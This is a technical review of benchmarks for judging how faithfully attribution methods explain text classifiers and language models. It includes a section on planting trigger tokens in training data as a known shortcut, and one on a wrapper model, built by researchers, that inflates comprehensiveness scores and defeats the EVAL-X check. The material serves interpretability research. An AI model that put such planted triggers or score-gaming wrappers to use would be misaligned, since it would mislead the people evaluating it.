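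Lee and Millan Arias call their result faithfulness, while Achtibat and colleagues call theirs plausibility. Plausibility is the more accurate term, because a program that searched the passage for the words of the answer would get nearly perfect top-1 accuracy without using the model's internals. To establish faithfulness, researchers would need evidence that the model relied on the matched span. They could, for example, change "1889" to "1925" in the passage and check that the model's answer changes too.

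Even then, the model needs the question as well as the span, and replacing "open" with "close" should change its answer. A method that ranks "open" first fails the top-1 test even though the word matters. Achtibat and colleagues concede that it is "not entirely accurate" to assume the model relies only on the span, but they consider the test good enough to identify a trend.

Their own table gives reason to be cautious about that trend. GradCAM and AtMan find the answer span for more than 80% of questions but do worse than random on film reviews. The reviews involve a different model, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a method can locate a copied answer well and still be poor at explaining a judgment based on many words.

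### Words that people marked in film reviews

Film reviews have no answer span, but the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues includes reviews with human rationales, which are snippets that people marked as supporting the label. Suppose people mark "pretty", "good" and "superb", and a method's four top-ranked words are "superb", "good", "casting" and "film". Two of the method's four words are marked, so its precision is 0.50, and it finds two of the three marked words, so its recall is 0.67.

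The score depends on how thoroughly the annotators marked the text. If they stopped once they had marked enough to justify the label, a method would lose precision for finding praise they had left unmarked.

A larger problem is that the model may not use the marked words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies of BERT classifiers trained on IMDb. When a review contained a rating such as "7 / 10", the classifiers had learned to largely ignore the rest of the text. A faithful method should rank the rating first for such a review, but it would look wrong if a reader had marked only the praise.

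As with answer spans, researchers can check whether the model depends on the marked words by removing them and rerunning it. A large drop would show that the marked words mattered, but the unmarked words could have mattered too.

### Asking another model to recover the answer

Known 1000 has no answer spans or human rationales, so Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a language model as a judge in a test they call answerability. They give Llama-3.3-70B the highest-scoring half of the words in a prompt and ask for the most probable one-word completion. The answerability rate is the share of prompts the judge completes correctly.

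The table compares the average rate across six models with the average faithfulness score on the same prompts. The faithfulness score sums Soft-NC and Soft-NS on a logarithmic scale where a random attribution scores 0. Noiser, the team's own method, adds a small amount of noise to one token at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answerability rate |
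|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 51% |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 45% |
| LIME | 0.44 | 39% |
| Input×gradient | 0.59 | 31% |
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 20% |

The methods rank quite differently in the two columns. Noiser is far ahead on faithfulness, but occlusion has the higher answerability rate. Last-layer attention is slightly worse than random on faithfulness, yet it matches input×gradient on answerability. Counting the judge's five most likely answers raises the answerability rate to 63% for occlusion and 60% for Noiser.

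One reason for the difference is that answerability depends on which facts the judge has learned. For the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", a 70-billion-parameter judge given "LeBron", "James" and "sport" will output "basketball" because it has learned who LeBron James is. But the smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, might have output "basketball" mainly because of "professionally plays the sport". A faithful attribution would then rank those words first, and the judge might reasonably output "football", so the method would lose a point even though it described the small model correctly.

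The published results don't include a rate for randomly chosen words, which makes the lower rates hard to interpret. Suppose a prompt has eight words and the judge needs two particular ones, such as a surname and "sport". A random half of the prompt would contain both 21% of the time, about the same as the rate for integrated gradients. If one word were enough, a random half would contain it 50% of the time, close to the rate for occlusion. The judge's accuracy on complete prompts would also be useful, since it shows roughly how high the rate could go.

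Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe answerability as a plausibility metric, an automated alternative to human judgment. That description is fair, and a high answerability rate shows that the chosen words are informative to a capable reader.

### Planting a rule during training

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model relies on by teaching it a rule themselves. Bastings and colleagues do this for text classifiers:

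1. Choose a rule, such as "the token #1 means the review is positive".
2. Copy some real reviews, insert the token at a random place in each, and give each copy the label that the rule dictates. Add the copies to the original training data.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data alone.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted token. The first model should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than chance.
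5. Run each attribution method on the first model and check whether the planted token comes top.

The fourth step distinguishes this method from scoring against human rationales because it tests whether the model learned the rule. Every model trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the planted examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The mixed-data models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary text, so they had learned the normal task as well.

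The team planted three kinds of rule. In the single-token rule, #0 or #1 alone decides the label. In the token-in-context rule, #0 or #1 decides the label only if another special token also appears in the text. In the ordered-pair rule, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label. For the last two rules, the team inserted some of the special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat one token alone as a sign that the rule applied.

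The main score is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. For the single-token rule, only the top token counts. For the other two rules, the top two count, so a method that always finds only one of the two planted tokens scores 0.50.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

The table shows precision on IMDb for BERT and an LSTM. The three numbers in each cell are for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair rules. All rows use the logit, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each review.

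| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector (L2) | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.41, 0.38, 0.41 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.20 |
| Input×gradient | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.67, 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 |
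| LIME | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 |

No method does well in every case. On BERT, the best is the L2 norm of the plain gradient, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign. Its precision is at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of rule and dataset (the datasets are IMDb, SST-2 and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). On the LSTM, its precision is perfect on IMDb when the rule involves a single token, but it finds only about half of the planted tokens when the rule involves two.

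A method that passes the easiest test can fail a slightly harder one on the same model. On the LSTM, input×gradient always ranks a single planted token first, but its precision falls to 0.35 with the token-in-context rule.

The settings matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its length cuts precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zeros to BERT's mask token raises precision from 0.59 to 0.99 for single tokens. With a zero baseline on BERT, integrated gradients has the same precision as input×gradient, so averaging over hundreds of steps did not improve precision. LIME's precision on BERT with the ordered-pair rule rises from 0.44 with 100 altered copies to 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000.

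Bastings and colleagues also report mean rank, how far down the ranking one has to go on average to find all the planted tokens. For the LSTM on the toxicity data with the ordered-pair rule, the L2 and average versions of the gradient have similar precision (0.56 and 0.60) but mean ranks of 13 and 21. A developer reading down the list would find both planted tokens much sooner with the L2 version.

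The accuracy tests show that a model learned the rule, but they don't quite prove that the planted token outweighs everything else in a particular review. A positive review with #1 inserted still contains praise, and the model has learned from praise too. The team therefore repeated the experiment with planted tokens that contradicted the original label and got very similar results, which reduces this concern. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not recur in another run.

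### Planting a fact in the prompt

Training a model with planted rules is much less practical for a large chat model than for BERT. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues plant a fact in the prompt instead. They hide the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long, unrelated text and ask for the password at the end. The zone is made up, so the model can't know its password from training, whereas it may remember the answer to a SQuAD question.

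After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute the hit ratio, which is the share of total attribution that falls on the instructions, the planted sentence and the question. Counting the question as relevant also avoids penalising a method for highlighting it, as the SQuAD test does.

They tested established methods mainly on Llama-2-7B. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the attribution went to the unrelated text, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens this share exceeded 90%. Much of the misplaced attribution went to punctuation and common words such as "the". Their method, which learns how much extra attention to each token would raise the probability of the answer, did 10 to 30% better than the others.

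The 90% figure needs a comparison with chance, because the hit ratio expected by chance falls as prompts get longer. Suppose the relevant parts of the prompt add up to 150 tokens. Giving every token the same score would produce a hit ratio of 23% with 500 tokens of unrelated text and 1.5% with 10,000. A method with a hit ratio of 10% on the longer prompt would be almost seven times better than chance. Zhang and colleagues include this equal-score baseline. Several methods come close to it beyond 2,000 tokens, so the falling chance level explains only part of the drop in hit ratio.

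The hit ratio is also much stricter than top-1 accuracy on long prompts. A method could give "Yin" a score of 0.05, far above any other token, and still spread 90% of its total over 10,000 tokens at 0.00009 each. Its hit ratio would be low even though "Yin" clearly ranks first. Which metric is more useful depends on whether readers will look at the top few tokens or interpret the size of the scores.

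Zhang and colleagues assume that the unrelated text does not influence the answer. This is reasonable for the text's meaning, but its length might still have an effect. When they planted three conflicting passwords, the model tended to give the first, so the position of a sentence matters. Deleting parts of the unrelated text and recording the probability of "Yin" would test the assumption.

### Mixing sentences with different labels

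Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, use a similar idea for classifiers. They take only sentences that the model classifies correctly and join them in random order into a "mosaic", with half from the class they want to explain and half from other classes. Evidence for the class should then be in its own sentences, and evidence against it should be in the others.

The TextFocus score is the share of attribution that falls on the correct side. TextFocus first divides each sentence's attribution by the sentence's length so that long sentences don't dominate. For a group of sentences, P is then the amount of positive attribution and N the amount of negative attribution, ignoring its sign.

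$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{other}}}$$

For example, suppose the mosaic is "A superb film. The casting was weird." and the target is "Positive". If the first sentence has 0.30 of positive attribution and 0.05 of negative, and the second has 0.10 of positive and 0.15 of negative, the score is (0.30 + 0.15)/0.60 = 0.75. An unsigned method that gave both sentences equal attention would score 0.50.

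Mariotti and colleagues compared six methods on three classification tasks, using DistilBERT models, and concluded that integrated gradients was the best overall in faithfulness and computing requirements. This is compatible with the finding of Bastings and colleagues that the plain gradient beat integrated gradients on BERT, because that finding was based on the gradient's length. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient instead, since TextFocus needs signed scores. In the tests of Bastings and colleagues, the averaged gradient found only about 40% of the planted tokens in BERT, and integrated gradients with a mask baseline did better.

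Mosaics need no retraining and use natural sentences, but the model's training data contained no such contradictory texts. Positive sentences can also contain negative words. If a review praised a film "despite the weird casting", a method that correctly gave "weird" a negative score would lose points. The score also doesn't measure whether a method found the right word within a sentence.

### Known mechanisms and natural text

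Researchers have the most control when they build the model by hand, because they know every step of its calculation. Bastings and colleagues mention Hao (2020), who used such networks. They also mention Zhou and colleagues (2021), who deliberately corrupted data, mostly images, and in one experiment checked whether attention points to words known to correlate with the label.

Researchers can use a hand-built model to test one difficulty at a time, such as leave-one-out's failure to credit words that duplicate each other. But knowing the whole program doesn't determine which scores are right. If a program outputs 1 only when a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1 and Shapley values give each 0.5, and both methods identify the right words. Known mechanisms are more useful for checking which tokens a method ranks highest than for checking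 the exact scores.

Bastings and colleagues prefer to plant a rule in a model that also learns from real data, since results from hand-built models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Even in their own tests, the best method for BERT was mediocre on an LSTM, and success with one planted token didn't predict success with two. None of their models is a large language model of the kind that Jantsch and colleagues tested. Unlike praise in a film review, a planted token never appears in the original data, always has the same meaning, and decides the label by itself or with one other token.

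Planted evidence is most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find a planted token that alone decides the label, there is little reason to trust it on a review where the evidence is subtle, at least for the same model and settings. Finding the token is a weaker reason to trust a method, and it counts most when the planted rule resembles the one a developer suspects the model is using.

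The ratings in IMDb reviews could provide a test closer to natural text. Researchers could change only the rating in a review, for example from "7 / 10" to "3 / 10", and keep the reviews where the model's label flips. They would then know that the rating was decisive without having planted anything in training, and they could check which methods rank it first. This test would cover only reviews that contain a rating, and a method can find a compact rating more easily than scattered praise.

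## Checking whether the score itself can be trusted

The main objection to removal benchmarks is that the target's probability may fall because the altered text is out-of-distribution, rather than because evidence was removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be on photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, a standard classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on images altered in the same way, and its accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information, so most of the first drop occurred because the altered images were unlike the original classifier's training data.

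A simulation by the same team shows how this can distort a benchmark's results. Only four of the 16 features in their data were informative, and they removed the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy should have held steady until three quarters of the features were gone, and it did when they retrained the model after each removal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so a removal test would have scored a completely wrong ranking favorably.

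Language models may be less fragile. Jantsch and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B stayed confident about most film reviews after random removals. Comparing each method with a random ranking also cancels out any damage that every removal causes equally, but not damage that depends on which tokens are missing, such as the extra harm from blanking a prompt's last word.

### Why unnatural inputs are a problem

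Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that unnatural inputs are a problem, but reject the usual reason, which is that they make it unclear why a model's confidence fell. They argue that a single trained model's confidence fell because of how that model responds to the replaced tokens, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

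Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for it therefore depends mostly on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the lone mask 0.5 and the other 0.8. Masking "superb" then lowers the probability by 0.45 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

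Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a more unnatural input. The two best options were BERT's mask token and hiding the removed tokens from the model's attention. Zero vectors, which Jantsch and colleagues use, lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Deletion, which Hong and colleagues use, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the same data by up to 4.72 points more than hiding tokens did. Both results come from small fine-tuned classifiers, so they may not hold for chat models.

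### Retraining after removal

The remedy of Hooker and colleagues is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Run the attribution method on every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with other shares, and do the same for a random ranking.

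If accuracy falls faster than it does under the random ranking, the method found informative features. In these tests, which used only images, the popular methods plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking. Both combine many noisy gradient maps, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance.

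ROAR takes a lot of compute. With 18 methods, five removal levels, three datasets and five runs each, the experiment took 1,350 training runs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) raise two other objections in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. The retrained model isn't the one the attribution was supposed to explain, and the pattern of removed words can reveal the label. Suppose a method removes the praise from positive reviews and leaves complaints such as "weird casting". The new model can learn that a review with gaps and a few mild complaints was positive, so its accuracy can stay high even though the method removed the right words.

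*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps, in which the scores spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Text has no exact equivalent, but giving similar scores to every word in a phrase comes close.

### Training the model on masked text

A remedy that takes less compute is to train the model once, on a mixture of complete and partly masked texts, so that the benchmark's altered inputs resemble its training data. For each training example, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing tokens.

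The scores changed considerably. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points with an ordinary model to 36 with one trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues think scores are higher with ordinary models because it is easier to find fragments that push their confidence to 0 or 1. The ranking of methods changed less. LIME rose from seventh to fourth of eight on SNLI sufficiency, but integrated gradients came last on BoolQ comprehensiveness with both kinds of model.

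Madsen and colleagues use a similar procedure with RoBERTa. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the rest, because a removal test uses that whole range and models like RoBERTa are normally trained with only about 15% of tokens masked. They also check whether the altered texts resemble those the model was trained on, by comparing the model's internal vectors for them with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. This check is useful because an attribution method doesn't mask at random. For example, removing all the praise from a review leaves a pattern that random masking would rarely produce. The team acknowledges that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

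Across 16 classification datasets, methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful on these models than gradient methods. Madsen and colleagues had predicted this, since leave-one-out also feeds the model unnatural inputs when computing its scores. Some gradient methods improved as well.

Both procedures produce a new model, which limits their use. They suit a developer who is about to fine-tune a classifier anyway, but someone who wants to explain an existing chat model would end up explaining a different one.

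### Letting a second model rewrite the words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the explained model alone and make the altered text more natural. They train a second model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

1. Get the explained model's label for a text, such as "positive".
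2. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second choice, "negative".
4. If the model's label doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A method scores better if the label flips after fewer changes. To check whether the edited texts were natural, the team used the explained model's probabilities, counting a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the range across three attribution methods, for film-review sentences and two versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

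| How the tokens were replaced | Unnatural texts, fine-tuned Gemma | Unnatural texts, instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |

The instruction-tuned version flagged most of the conventionally altered texts as unnatural. The fine-tuned classifier apparently flagged almost none, even though a sentence full of mask tokens is unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning reduces a model's general knowledge of language, so the classifier's low numbers may partly mean that it can no longer recognise odd text.

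The ranking of attribution methods followed the same pattern. On the fine-tuned model, all the ways of replacing tokens produced similar rankings. On the instruction-tuned model, the rankings from the three editors agreed with one another, but those from deletion, masking and hidden tokens agreed poorly with each other and with the editors' rankings. Benchmarks that blank out tokens in prompts to chat models, such as that of Jantsch and colleagues, may therefore give unreliable rankings. However, the three editors were trained on the same task, so their agreement doesn't prove that their ranking is right.

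On IMDb, the average share of tokens masked was as follows (averaged here over the three editors, with lower numbers better):

| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector (L1) | 30.6% | 42.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| Input×gradient | 36.3% | 41.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Random | 43.2% | 45.8% |

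Gradient length scores best on the fine-tuned model, as it did when Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in BERT's training data. Integrated gradients does no better than random there, though the experiment used only five steps and the method might improve with more. On the instruction-tuned model, the methods are within two points of one another, which is weak evidence for any ranking. The experiment used 200 reviews, and a review whose label never flips counts as 50%, which brings all the averages closer together.

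Rewriting also changes what the test measures, because the editor adds new evidence as well as removing the old. If "long" is removed from "a long film", the editor can replace it with "dreadful" and flip the label, even if the model had ignored "long". A method could therefore score well by choosing places where a strong adjective fits.

### When the same evidence appears twice

Natural text doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose a film review says "superb" twice, and the model responds to removals as follows (the numbers are invented):

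| Words removed | Probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| The first "superb" | 0.94 |
| The second "superb" | 0.94 |
| "film" | 0.93 |
| Both "superb"s | 0.55 |

Leave-one-out scores each "superb" at 0.01 and "film" at 0.02, so it ranks the filler word highest. A removal test with a cut-off of two tokens would detect this error, because removing "film" and one "superb" leaves the probability above 0.9, while removing both instances of "superb" lowers it to 0.55. But at that cut-off, a method that finds only one "superb" scores about as badly as a method that misses both.

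Madsen and colleagues address this by recomputing the attribution after each removal. After one "superb" is removed, the other's leave-one-out score is 0.94 − 0.55 = 0.39, which moves it to the top of the list. Removing 10% of the tokens at a time takes about ten attributions per text instead of one. The result also applies to a series of attributions, whereas a user normally sees only the first, in which "film" still outranks "superb".

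Redundancy causes a different problem for ROAR. If the original model used only the first "superb", a model retrained without it can use the second. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct attribution for the original model looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop at higher removal levels.

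### Methods that optimise the test

One way to find duplicates is to try removing many sets of words and choose the set whose removal lowers the probability most. But comprehensiveness measures this same drop, so the method optimises the score used to evaluate it.

Hase and colleagues show how effective it can be to search directly for sets of tokens that score well on a benchmark. Their random search draws random sets of tokens, scores each with the benchmark's own formula and returns the best. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text. The results are in percentage points, and "masked" refers to models also trained on masked text.

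| Method | BoolQ comprehensiveness (higher is better), ordinary / masked | SNLI sufficiency (lower is better), ordinary / masked |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 72.78 / 47.80 | −1.65 / 14.16 |
| Random search | 55.78 / 31.62 | −1.54 / 15.38 |
| LIME | 52.02 / 36.25 | 20.00 / 27.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.80 / 12.20 | 43.76 / 32.91 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and two kinds of model. Only parallel local search consistently beat random search.

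Hase and colleagues recommend using parallel local search to produce explanations, provided the model has trained on masked text. Madsen and colleagues also favour optimising the score on such models. This is reasonable if an important word is defined as one whose removal lowers the probability, because the best explanation is then the one with the best score. But once a method optimises the score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the method works. That evidence has to come from a test the search didn't use, such as planted shortcuts.

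Optimising the score can also select text that doesn't explain the model's prediction. On a dataset about medical trials, parallel local search reached a sufficiency of −20.76, which means the model was about 21 points more confident with at most half of each document than with the whole. Training on masked text hardly changed this (−20.33). Because the selected text raised the model's confidence, it can't be a simple account of the model's original confidence in its prediction from the full document.

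Methods can have a milder form of this advantage without any search. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that two common scores match the way particular methods work. The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts the effect of random removals. ContextCite fits its scores to those effects, and it had the highest score in all nine of their main comparisons. The top-1 drop measures the effect of removing the highest-scoring passage, and leave-one-out scores each passage by the effect of removing it. AttriBoT, the leave-one-out approximation by Liu and colleagues, led on the top-1 drop in six of the nine comparisons. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure when both use the same passages and the same removal, so ContextCite's lead in the other three must come from AttriBoT's approximations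 or a difference in set-up.

Using several scores helps only if they measure different things and readers can see where they conflict. In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues compared scores across various methods and models and found a correlation of only 0.29 between two removal tests. One removes the most relevant parts first, as a disruption test does, and the other is the removal gap used in the tests of relevance propagation. This correlation seems to come from images, so it may differ for the film reviews in the same benchmark.

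### Raising the score without improving the explanation

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its labels or explanations on ordinary text. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

Their trick relies on how easy it is to recognise a fragment. They train a detector to distinguish complete reviews, reviews reduced to their top-ranked words and reviews with those words removed. For the last two, it also identifies the label that the original model predicted. A wrapper around the original model then behaves as follows:

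- If the text is complete, it returns the original model's output.
- If the text contains only the top-ranked words, it returns the predicted label with a confidence of 1.
- If the top-ranked words are missing, it gives the predicted label a confidence of 0.

The table shows the result on film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. Hsia and colleagues reverse the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores, and their sum can't exceed 1.

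| Method | Comprehensiveness, before and after | Sufficiency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18, 0.89 | −0.11, −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26, 0.83 | −0.08, −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38, 0.82 | −0.01, 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.06, 0.12 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words score higher on comprehensiveness than any real method does without it. The row for random words is identical to the one for BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the other rows are enough to support the conclusion. Sufficiency changed little because the original model was already 86% confident when it saw only the top-ranked words. It was 78% confident without them, so comprehensiveness had much more room to rise.

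A defender of these scores could reply that the wrapped model is a different model, and that the score describes it correctly because it does lose all confidence when the selected words are missing. The trick also requires control over the model. Jantsch and colleagues test every method on the same unmodified Llama, so no method can gain from a wrapper. The result is therefore most serious for benchmarks such as ERASER, where a team submits a model together with its explanations.

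This reply is right about deliberate cheating, but it doesn't fix the underlying weakness, which is that the score depends on how a model treats fragments. That may have little to do with how the model reads a complete review. Two models can behave identically on every real review and still have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89 for the same explanations. Training on masked text makes how a model treats fragments less arbitrary, but it wouldn't stop someone from adding a wrapper, because fragments are still easy to recognise.

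Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, to detect explanations that merely encode the answer, such as highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". They took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator got 83.7% of the labels right, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews. This was just within their limit of a 10% drop for an honest explanation. The model might well have used words like "superb", so these explanations weren't necessarily wrong, but Hsia and colleagues chose the words without checking whether the model used them, and EVAL-X couldn't detect this.

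### Scrambling the model's weights

Randomisation tests check attribution methods without removing words. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reason that a model's weights contain what it has learned, so an attribution that explains the model should change when the weights do. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient attribution is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights change.

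One test randomises the trained model's weights, either starting with a single layer and adding more until the whole network is random, or randomising one layer at a time and leaving the rest intact. A related test trains a second model on the same data with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real task. If a method gives nearly the same attributions for the trained model and the randomised or shuffled-label model, it can't be explaining what the trained model learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation was among the methods that failed, despite doing well on other measures.

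The test is easy to apply to a language model. For the Audible prompt, a researcher would compute the scores for "Amazon", randomise the last layer, compute them again and compare the two rankings. A program that highlights every proper noun would fail because its output never changes. The researcher would need to average the comparison over many prompts, since two random rankings of four words have a rank correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

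*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied these tests to both kinds of classifier. For integrated gradients on an image model, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized and stayed there. Integrated gradients therefore passed the test, but the paper also suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change may be noise.

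The result can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In a photograph with one main object, both maps may highlight that object because there is little else to highlight. Short factual prompts could cause the same problem, since "Audible.com" is the most distinctive word for almost any model.

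Passing the test is weak evidence for a method. A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass, because its scores would always change. The test is useful for rejecting methods that ignore the model, but it can't rank the ones that remain.

### Evidence in the text and knowledge in the model

Even a sound removal score measures only what happens when the text is missing. Trinh and colleagues tested whether it can also show if information came from the prompt or from the model's training. In one of their examples, a correct passage of programming documentation gets a low score because the model had already learned its content in training. The same could happen with the Eiffel Tower passage.

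They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from a document collection they used to fine-tune the models, and three came from a collection they held back. Without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The team tested four methods that score passages, and three of them predicted the effects of removal well. On three other datasets, ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores were 0.77 to 0.97 and AttriBoT's were 0.75 to 0.94. TracLLM, which narrows down the important passages step by step, scored 0.64 to 0.82. TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal vectors for the response and the passages, scored only 0.11 to 0.56.

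None of the methods could distinguish the two kinds of passage. Every method had an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.5, which is what random guessing would give. TokenShapley was the most accurate, labelling 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The methods don't produce such labels, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they counted a passage as new information if it received at least an equal share of the total score, and as already known to the model otherwise. The rule assumes that a low score means the model knew the content, but a passage can also score low because it is irrelevant or because another passage repeats it. The reference labels are also imperfect because they record which collection a passage came from, and a model may know the content of a held-back passage from its original training. The chance-level result therefore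 shows that these scores can't identify a passage's source, but it doesn't show that the methods misjudged the effect of removing the passage.

Trinh and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed how the methods ranked the passages. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. They count this against the methods, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model already knows the answer. But if faithfulness means describing what the model relied on, the ranking should change when fine-tuning makes a passage unnecessary.
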